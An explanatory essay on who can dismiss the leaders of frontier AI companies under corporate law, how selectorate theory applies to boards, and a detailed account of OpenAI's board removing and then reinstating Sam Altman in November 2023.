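# Who can remove the leaders of an AI company, and whether that constrains safety

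## How a company's chief executive is appointed and removed

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Their chief executives have a large say in how much testing those systems undergo and when the public gets them. Most of these companies have promised, in some form, to hold back a system that proves too dangerous. A chief executive who broke that promise would answer to whoever can dismiss them, normally the board of directors under company law.

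On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, who in its view had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, he was set to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him were set to leave, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, its largest investor and supplier, brought him back, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Neither had any right to choose or remove OpenAI's directors, yet they reversed a dismissal that the board had the legal power to make, meaning that charters, contracts and statutes entitled it to do so.

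### From shareholders to the chief executive

OpenAI's business and its rival Anthropic are both corporations under the law of Delaware, the state whose company law matters most in the United States. Such a corporation runs under a charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), which its founders file with the state, and bylaws, which are its internal rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs others in managing it, unless the charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law, because it gives the power to manage the company to the board rather than the shareholders.

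Shareholders vote on who sits on the board. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires an annual election, and if a company goes thirteen months without one, any shareholder or director can ask a court to order it. By default, the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority, so an unopposed nominee can win with a single vote.

The directors then choose the officers, including the chief executive, in whatever way the bylaws prescribe or the board decides. They can dismiss an officer without asking the shareholders, and the statute requires no grounds, though an executive's contract may make the dismissal expensive. Under the default rules, a majority of the seats is a quorum and a majority of the directors present decides, so on a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive.

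But directors cannot dismiss each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces this rule to cases including *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010). In that case, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board. A chief executive who is also a director therefore remains a director after the board dismisses them, until the shareholders remove them. If two people claim the same office, the Court of Chancery can decide who holds it, and the ousted officer is among those who may bring the case.

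### Removing the directors

Shareholders who want a different chief executive usually have to persuade the board to make the change or replace its directors. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the entire board, "with or without cause", and they don't have to wait for the annual election. "Cause" roughly means serious misconduct or neglect of duty, but shareholders don't have to give any justification for a removal.

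The main exception is a company with a classified, or staggered, board, which splits its directors into two or three groups and puts only one group up for election each year. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders of such a company can remove a director only for cause. The Delaware courts have made cause so hard to show that *Deal Lawyers* (2020), a practitioners' newsletter, calls this route unrealistic for anyone trying to take over a board. With three groups, a new majority owner must win two annual elections to gain control, and the company can hold them as much as thirteen months apart. Few bidders will keep an offer open for that long, so directors with staggered terms can simply refuse a hostile bid (*Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision*, 2016). Not every technology company has this protection; Meta, for example, put all twelve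 of its directors up for election at its annual meeting (Meta, 2026).

Where removal without cause is available, it can be quick. Unless the charter prohibits it, shareholders may act by written consent. Holders of enough votes to carry a decision sign a document, and the decision takes effect without a meeting or advance notice to the other shareholders. A single majority shareholder could remove a board this way in an afternoon, so many listed companies prohibit written consent in their charters.

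When a board seat becomes empty between elections, the remaining directors fill it by default, even if they are too few for a quorum or only one is left. Directors who have announced that they will resign on a later date can also vote on their own replacements. So directors under pressure to leave can negotiate a say in who replaces them in exchange for resigning. But once the directors in office make up less than a majority of the full board, holders of 10 percent of the votes can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election.

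### Shares with unequal votes

All of this assumes that shareholders have votes in proportion to the shares they own. Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter says otherwise, and the charters of founder-led technology companies often do. The common arrangement is a dual-class structure, in which the public buys Class A shares with one vote each while the founder and other insiders keep Class B shares with ten. Meta has this structure. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that files shareholder proposals, describes it in arguing that Meta's votes should be reported by share class.

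Shares with ten votes each can let a founder control a company while owning only a small part of it. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of those shares has ten votes while everyone else's have one. The founder then has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes, which is more than half when *f* is greater than one eleventh. A founder can therefore sell about 90 percent of the company and still elect every director. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls more than 61 percent of its votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a proposal to end the arrangement. If he alone held the ten-vote shares, he would need to own only between 13 and 14 percent of the company to have 61 percent of the votes.

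A charter can also reserve particular seats on the board for one class of shares. Only holders of that class can elect the directors in those seats or remove them without cause. The shares need not be worth anything. At Anthropic, a body of trustees elects most of the directors through a class of stock with no claim on the company's profits. OpenAI's charity also appoints the directors of OpenAI's business through a special class of stock, and would keep that right even if its financial stake shrank.

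SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules do not apply to it. Its Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board, and only their vote can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so only he can remove himself, as Axios noted in *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). This is unusual even among companies with dual-class shares. Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk* that the board of a typical public company can dismiss its chief executive, founder or not. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could vote them out at the next annual meeting. Three officials responsible for large public pension funds in New York and California, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, objected in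 their *Letter to SpaceX* that SpaceX's arrangement restricts shareholders more than those at Meta or at Alphabet, Google's parent.

Stock exchanges call a firm a "controlled company" when one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such firms from some of its governance rules, chiefly the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. SpaceX told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that it would use the exemptions. But the label is a poor guide to who can dismiss whom. Anthropic is also a controlled company, according to its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), yet its founders cannot elect most of its board, even with 50.1 percent of the general vote.

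### What directors owe, and who can take them to court

Directors' legal duties give them some of their reasons to dismiss a chief executive. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe these duties to the shareholders, and have traditionally had to maximise the value of the shareholders' stake, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Judges normally presume that directors made a decision properly if they informed themselves and had no personal interest in it. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties, usually on the company's behalf. Customers and members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if a product has harmed them, and must rely on other branches of law.

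OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a for-profit form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

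Directors satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions could fail this test. The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it does not have to publish the report.

Only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. That values the whole business at about $500 billion, so shareholders would have needed about $10 billion in stock to sue. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less,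 so Anthropic's listing in November 2026 allowed many more investors to sue. A PBC's directors may put either safety or profit first with little fear of a lawsuit.

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can enforce that duty. Delaware applies most of its rules on boards to charities by substituting "members" for shareholders, but many charities have no voting members, and their directors choose their own successors. The charity that controls OpenAI's business answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original plan, argues that these officials could in principle step in if the charity's directors failed to remove business directors who were undermining the charity's mission. The law of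 ordinary corporations and PBCs does not provide for a public authority with no financial stake in a company to force a change in its leadership.

### The companies and their promises

Five developers come up repeatedly below. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose board can dismiss Altman, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that board. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its seven-member board can dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and has no independent board. Its head, Demis Hassabis, is in effect a senior manager whom Alphabet's leadership can replace. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops AI models within a much larger business, led by Zuckerberg and a board that he can outvote. Musk leads xAI, which makes the Grok models, and he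 held more than 82 percent of the votes in SpaceX when SpaceX went public, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

| Company | Leader | Who can dismiss the leader | Who chooses that body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Board of OpenAI Group | OpenAI Foundation; a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some directors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Board of Anthropic | Trustees elect four of seven directors; shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three |
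| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Board of Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg casting most of the votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares | Nobody; Musk owns most of these shares |

A safety commitment here means a public promise to test, delay, restrict or stop an AI system under stated conditions. One of the oldest is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders worried that the final stage of development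 would become a race with no time for precautions.

The Charter's promise to help a rival survives in a limited form, because the attorneys general made OpenAI's business adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't. Somebody also has to judge whether a rival is close to building AGI and takes safety seriously enough to deserve help, and a company with a great deal to lose could easily decide against it.

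More routine promises also leave room for discretion. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board.

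## What a winning coalition is, and how the theory fits a company

Company law determines who may vote to dismiss a chief executive, but how those people vote depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose. Selectorate theory, from political science, explains how leaders keep the support they need and what they must give in return. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it mainly for governments and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), a version for general readers by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, also covers companies.

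The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that no leader can do so alone. Even Louis XIV of France, supposedly an absolute monarch, needed the support of courtiers, army officers and officials, who could otherwise have helped a rival replace him. On this view, leaders behave differently mainly because they must satisfy different numbers of people, and their characters matter much less.

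### Selectorates, coalitions and rewards

The selectorate is everyone who has a recognised part in choosing a leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose combined support is enough to keep the leader in office. In the theory, *S* is the size of the selectorate and *W* is the size of the winning coalition.

*Holding On To Power* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2024), an extract from the *Handbook*, gives examples of both. Every adult in the Soviet Union could vote, so *S* was huge, but a small group inside the Communist Party decided who led the country, so *W* was tiny. A British prime minister in a two-party contest needs the support of about a quarter of the voters, because half the votes in half the constituencies is enough to win. A typical listed company has millions of shareholders with a legal say in who runs it, but its winning coalition is often no more than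 10 to 15 people, namely the directors and a few senior managers.

Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, which go only to members of the coalition, or with public goods, which benefit everyone. For a government, private goods include contracts, jobs and bribes, and public goods include national defence and the rule of law. In a company, the private goods are directors' fees, executive pay, perks and stock options. Dividends and a rising share price are closest to public goods because they reach every shareholder, although people with more shares get more of them. Leaders can keep whatever they don't have to spend on these rewards, or use it for their own projects.

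### The price of loyalty

A challenger to a leader has to win over some of the leader's supporters. The challenger can promise them a great deal, but they can't be sure the challenger will keep those promises. Once in power, new leaders find out whom they get on with and trust, and they often drop people who helped them win. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers after the Cuban revolution in January 1959, and 12 of them had resigned or lost their posts by the end of that year. The risk to a supporter is greater when more people could fill their place.

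A simplified version of the theory's mathematical model shows how much this helps the leader. Suppose a leader has a budget of 100 in each period and pays each of *W* supporters an amount *z*. A challenger can offer to divide the whole budget among the same number of supporters, so each would get 100/*W*, but only once. After that, the challenger picks a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate, and a supporter who defected has a chance of *W*/*S* of being in it. Supporters prefer money now to money later, so they value a payment in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same payment today. A supporter will stay loyal if

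*z* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 100/*W* + [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × (*W*/*S*) × *z*

The left side is the value of receiving *z* in this period and every later one. The right side is the challenger's single large payment, plus the value of receiving *z* in later periods multiplied by the chance of keeping a place. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest total that the leader can get away with paying:

*W* × *z* = 100(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dW*/*S*)

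If *d* = 0.9 and the leader needs 10 supporters from a pool of 250, *W*/*S* is 0.04 and the leader has to pay them a total of only 10.4 out of 100. If the pool contains 20 people, *W*/*S* is 0.5 and the total rises to 18.2. Supporters cost less to keep when they are easy to replace, so the authors advise leaders to have a small coalition and a large selectorate.

Impatient supporters cost the leader more, because they care more about the challenger's immediate payment. With *d* = 0.5, the two totals would be about 51 and 67. Patience mostly benefits the leader here, although in game theory it usually makes cooperation easier.

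The formula is a special case of the model solved in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002). The formula applies when all rewards are private, supporters' satisfaction rises in proportion to their pay, and the coalition is no more than about half of the selectorate. In the model, the leader always survives because she knows exactly what a challenger can offer and matches it. The model therefore shows how much a leader must spend to stay in office, but it can't predict when she will fall. The paper does suggest that leaders with more money left over find it easier to survive a crisis, since they can use it to pay supporters extra.

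### When public goods become cheaper

Private rewards cost more as the coalition grows, because the leader has to pay each member separately. Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth 1 to each member. With 5 members, the leader can pay each of them 1 for a total of 5, which is cheaper than the public good. With 40 members, the payments would cost 40, so the public good is cheaper. The two cost the same when the coalition has 10 members (*W* = 10). People outside the coalition also get the public good, but only because it is the leader's cheapest way to satisfy the members.

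Public goods also make supporters less loyal. A supporter who defects, and whom the new leader then drops, loses all private rewards but still benefits from public goods. If the leader provided only public goods, supporters would lose nothing by defecting, and she would have to spend the whole 100 to match a challenger's offer. Leaders with large coalitions therefore have to do more for everybody and find it harder to stay in power. The theory predicts that leaders last longest, and do least for the population, when they depend on a few people from a large pool.

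Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put most listed companies in this category, along with autocracies that rig elections. Chief executives of these companies can spend little on buying loyalty and are largely free to spend the rest as they choose. Some political leaders have used this freedom well, as Lee Kuan Yew did in Singapore, and others have caused disasters, as Mao Zedong did with the Great Leap Forward. An AI company's chief executive could spend the surplus on safety, which mostly benefits people outside the selectorate, or on beating competitors to market. Coalition size alone doesn't determine which they will choose.

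### Tests on countries, and the dispute over *W*

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) compared countries and reported that those with larger winning coalitions had faster economic growth, better public health and more civil liberties. Such countries are also usually more democratic, so the book controlled for democracy in its statistics. Its authors believed this showed that coalition size mattered separately from the rest of democracy.

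*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that *The Logic of Political Survival* had not separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. The book had replaced each country's democracy score with only the part that the sizes of the winning coalition (*W*) and the selectorate (*S*) could not predict. Whatever democracy and coalition size explained jointly therefore counted as an effect of coalition size, just as if the book had left democracy out. When Clarke and Stone used the actual scores, 33 of 70 results lost their statistical significance or reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

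Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), where they accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests on 31 public and private goods, and coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of them. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the differences between countries than the other aspects of democracy did.

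However, better statistics could not fix the measurements. No government publishes the size of its winning coalition, so the authors inferred it from general features of each political system. Their measure of *W* had only five possible values and their measure of *S* only three. *W* and *W*/*S* had a correlation of 0.99, so the data could not separate the effect of having many supporters from the effect of having supporters who are hard to replace, although these have different roles in the theory. With an alternative measure of *W*/*S*, Clarke and Stone found 2 results that supported the theory, 10 that contradicted it and 17 that were inconclusive.

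*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) improves on the theory's earlier measure. The new measure uses data from V-Dem, a large research project based in Sweden that collects experts' ratings of political systems. It generally accounted for government policies better than eight standard measures of regime type did, even among dictatorships alone. This is stronger evidence than the original tests, though it again comes from the people who proposed the theory.

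Other researchers have tried to identify leaders' supporters directly. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises work that used expert ratings of which social groups supported each regime between 1789 and 2020. Regimes with larger and more varied support lasted longer. An otherwise average regime with one supporting group had about a 10 percent chance of collapsing in the following year, compared with less than 4 percent for a regime with ten or more. This need not contradict selectorate theory's prediction that leaders with larger coalitions lose power sooner, because a regime can survive a change of leader, as democracies do whenever a new government takes office. Larger coalitions made popular uprisings less likely to bring down a regime, but the researchers found no such effect for military coups.

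A more basic objection is that the theory treats all members of the selectorate as if they wanted the same things. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) argue in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that who is in the coalition matters at least as much as how many people are. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, China and Vietnam, where small elites held power but provided public goods and achieved rapid growth. The theory would predict outcomes closer to North Korea's. They also object that the theory largely leaves out pressure from people with no formal say, whom rulers sometimes have to placate to avoid a revolution.

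Both objections apply to AI companies. Five directors who fear a catastrophe and five who want a quick return on their investment form coalitions of the same size, but they would probably dismiss a chief executive for different reasons. People with no vote can also sometimes force a board to change its mind, as OpenAI's employees and Microsoft did.

### Tests on companies

Companies have written rules for choosing their leaders, which makes them easier to study than dictatorships in at least one respect. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson doubt that the terms "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are much use where no formal rules exist or nobody follows them. A company's charter and bylaws establish who can vote and how many votes a decision takes, but not which people the chief executive depends on in practice.

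Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, estimated the sizes of the winning coalition (*W*) and the selectorate (*S*) for 372 randomly chosen companies on the US stock market and another 91 that faced allegations of accounting fraud. They based *W* on the number of directors and officers and the number of officers with stock options, and *S* on the number of shares and how concentrated they were among large owners. The results for companies without fraud allegations fit the theory. Adding three people to the coalition was associated with a fall in private rewards from about 4 percent to about 3 percent of all rewards, and with about 10 percent higher growth in market value.

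The same study found that companies with larger coalitions were more likely to commit fraud. Its explanation is that chief executives at these companies are less secure and so have more to gain from hiding poor results. If that is right, making a chief executive easier to dismiss also gives them another reason to conceal bad news from the directors who could act on it.

These results are suggestive at best. A company with more directors and officers may be a different kind of company, and the effect of coalition size weakened when the paper compared each company only with itself over time. The paper attributes this to having only about three years of data per company. Yermack found in 1996 that larger boards reduced companies' value. The measure of *S* is also odd, because a company can double its number of shares by splitting each one in two without gaining any new owners.

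The *Handbook*'s main example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of the computer company Hewlett-Packard in 1999. She inherited a board of 14 directors, including three relatives of the founders, and within two years it had shrunk to 10. In 2002 she completed a merger with a competitor, Compaq, although two of the founders' sons, Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard, campaigned against it. Five of the 11 directors after the merger came from Compaq. Two years later, the directors' pay roughly doubled, to $200,000–$220,000 each, while dividends stayed the same. Fiorina had reduced her coalition, replaced many of its members and raised directors' pay, much as the theory recommends, but the board forced her out in February 2005.

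Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute Fiorina's failure to the amount of stock that some directors owned. Hewlett-Packard's shares had fallen from about $53 before her appointment to about $20. A director with shares worth $500 million gains $5 million if the price rises by 1 percent, so an extra $100,000 in fees makes little difference. A small coalition of large shareholders can therefore behave like a large coalition, because its members care most about the rewards that all shareholders receive.

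This explanation is incomplete. According to INSEAD's case study *Board Leadership Successions at Hewlett-Packard* (2016), the share price was rising and results were improving when the board dismissed Fiorina. Hewlett and Packard had both left the board by 2002, so their votes could not have decided the matter either. The theory fits what happened next better. Within a year, all the leading directors who had acted against Fiorina were gone. Supporters in the model take this risk when they help to replace a leader.

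### Employees who can leave and shareholders who can sell

The model assumes that supporters are interchangeable. Many directors more or less are, but a researcher who knows how to train the company's most advanced models may not be. Any new chief executive would want to keep her, so her chance of keeping her place after a change of leader is close to 1 instead of *W*/*S*. She therefore has little reason to fear a new leader, and the incumbent has to pay more for her loyalty. If the chance is 0.9 for every supporter, the leader's total payment rises from 10.4 to about 53. If it is 1, the leader has to pay out the entire budget.

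Supporters in the model also have nowhere else to go, whereas employees can leave for another company. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and staying to complain "voice". If each of the leader's 10 supporters, drawn from a pool of 250, could earn 5 per period at another company, she would have to pay them about 55 in total. She would have to offer more than the other job pays, and defecting would also be less risky, because a supporter whom the challenger drops could take that job instead of getting nothing.

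Shareholders can leave even more easily, by selling their shares. A shareholder's vote goes to whoever buys the share, whereas citizens generally can't sell their votes. Investors who dislike the chief executive may sell instead of organising opposition, which removes critics from the selectorate. But a challenger can buy enough shares to win an election, unless a founder holds most of the votes. Shares that carry votes generally cost more than those that don't, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note in their fraud study. The difference is usually small in the United States, but one study of Italy found a difference of 82 percent. Investors there were apparently willing to pay a lot for a chance at the private rewards of control.

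Companies also have a different rule for removing leaders. In the model, a challenger must assemble a complete coalition before the old leader loses power. A board can dismiss a chief executive without having a successor ready, so the people who want a change need to agree only that the current leader should go. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect leaders who face such a rule to recruit more supporters than they need, so that they could lose one or two and still keep their position.

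### Minimal winning coalitions and vetoes

Counting supporters is less useful when some matter more than others, so it helps to list the groups that could decide the question. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can decide the question but could not if any one member left.

An invented company has five directors: Ana, who is the chief executive, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve. Each has one vote, all of them attend, and it takes three votes to dismiss Ana. She will vote for herself, so her opponents need three of the other four directors, and there are four such groups. Ana needs only two of the four on her side, and there are six ways to choose them. She can lose any particular colleague's support as long as she keeps two others. This board is close to the case the theory describes, because the other four directors are interchangeable and all that matters is how many of them support her.

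Shareholders often have unequal numbers of votes, and their power is not always proportional to those votes. If three shareholders own 45, 45 and 10 percent of the votes, any two of them have a majority, so the smallest is as powerful as the others. If they own 51, 29 and 20 percent, the largest is a winning coalition alone and the other two never affect the result. A founder who is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes doesn't need anyone else's support to keep the job, so selectorate theory has little to add.

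Sometimes a decision also needs a specific person's agreement. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls a person or group a veto player if the status quo can't change without their consent. The US president and each house of Congress are examples, although a large enough majority in Congress can override the president. Suppose that Eve represents a major investor and the company's charter forbids the board to dismiss Ana without Eve's consent. The other directors now need Eve and two more votes. Eve can keep Ana in office by refusing consent, but she can't remove Ana on her own.

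A veto protects whatever is already in place, so its effect on safety depends on which decision it covers. A safety committee that can veto the release of a new model restrains the chief executive, while an investor who can veto the chief executive's dismissal protects them. Tsebelis's later book *Veto Players* argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises or their views move further apart. A company may require several bodies to approve a dismissal in order to prevent a rash decision, but this also makes a reckless chief executive harder to remove.

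### Legal power and effective power

*Veto Players*, a textbook chapter on the same theory, explains that some vetoes arise from politics rather than from a charter, as when a party joins a governing coalition and can bring it down by leaving. A company's workers and suppliers can acquire a similar power. Here, an essential supporter means a person or firm that has no vote but whose withdrawal would stop the company from working.

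Essential supporters fall outside selectorate theory's winning coalition because they have no recognised part in choosing the leader. The V-Dem researchers use a broader definition that would include many of them. It covers any group that supports a regime and would make the regime substantially more likely to lose power by withdrawing that support, even if the group has no direct role in making policy.

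Suppose Ana's company depends on 20 researchers who would all resign if the board dismissed her, and it can't replace them in time to stay in business. Ben, Carla and Dev vote her out anyway. Their decision is legally valid. But if the researchers resign, the directors must either take Ana back or let the company fail, and most boards would take her back.

The directors have the legal power to dismiss Ana, but they lack effective power, which is the ability to make a decision that still stands after everyone else has reacted to it. The researchers have no legal power over her job, but her dismissal can't last unless they accept it, so they are in effect a veto player, even though the charter doesn't mention them.

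| Arrangement | Smallest groups that can dismiss Ana for good | Smallest groups that can keep her |
|---|---|---|
| Each director has one vote | Any three of the other four directors | Ana and any two others |
| Eve must also consent | Eve and any two of Ben, Carla and Dev | Eve alone, or Ana and any two of Ben, Carla and Dev |
| The researchers would resign | Any three of the other four directors, if the researchers accept it | The researchers together, or Ana and any two other directors |

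The researchers' power depends on acting together, since the company could probably manage without any one of them. If they all follow the advice of a senior scientist they trust, that scientist may be the only one whose support Ana needs. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a detailed summary of the 2003 book, describes the same pattern in elections. When a group votes as its leader directs, politicians have reason to reward the leader and may ignore the rest of the group.

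Legal power is fairly easy to establish from a company's charter and contracts. Effective power is harder to judge beforehand, because it depends on how people would react to a decision the board has not yet made. Employees may threaten to resign and then stay, or leave without warning. Directors considering whether to dismiss a chief executive have to estimate these reactions, and often they can't ask, because asking would reveal the plan to the chief executive.

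## Legal power without effective power at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had to make such an estimate before they dismissed Altman in November 2023, and got it badly wrong. Much of what happened in the four days before they agreed to take him back became public only in 2025 and 2026, when the people involved gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

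### A majority with no votes to spare

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a for-profit business, and the charity's board governed both. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and owned no shares in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

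On November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. All four were needed because, with all six directors voting, one defection would have produced a tie. If Altman and Brockman had stayed away, four was the smallest quorum under Delaware's default rules. The four also removed both men from the board. Directors of an ordinary company can't remove each other, but this charity had no shareholders to do it.

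Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several directors left in quick succession for various reasons.

The majority might not have lasted. In April 2023, Altman and Brockman suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reports from Toner's deposition that she thought this was an excuse to get rid of a director who had started to supervise the company more actively. The directors also couldn't agree on new members. Candidates included AI safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups.

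In October, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley denied saying. The directors had a reason to act quickly, because a vote to dismiss Altman would have been tied at three each if one of his allies had taken Toner's seat.

The directors also had a reason to act secretly. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

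The directors had considered milder measures. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese business magazine article based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Toner proposed setting Altman specific goals and reviewing his performance after 12 months. Sutskever expected him to meet the goals without becoming a better manager. On the evening of November 16, the directors told Murati of their decision by video call. She accepted the interim post and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft.

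### From dismissal to reinstatement

On November 17, Sutskever dismissed Altman over a video call. OpenAI (2023) published the board's explanation that his lack of candour had hindered its ability to do its job. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial, reports Altman's later testimony that he warned the directors that announcing this in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it.

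The directors expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft initially accepted the change, saying it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI's staff met, and Murati read out a question asking whether a specific event had led to the dismissal. Sutskever said he couldn't give details and advised staff to reread the statement.

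Over the weekend, more employees resigned and Altman began discussing his return with board members. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. According to the same coverage by Field and Lopatto, Toner testified that she thought the merger worth considering "among our set of difficult options". Sutskever opposed it, and the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

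Murati was using her new position to bring Altman back. She rehired him as an employee, and on Sunday, November 19, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. The board also said that day that it stood by the dismissal. Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, "Not putting my name on this," apparently referring to that statement. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted her to ask how her talks with the directors were going, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

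On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and Nadella offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Employees sent the board a letter threatening to accept. Murati was the first to sign, and more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually did, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview with her. Sutskever signed too. He said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, according to Hetzner and Ivanova's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

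Shear didn't support the board unconditionally either. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter's account of the week. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

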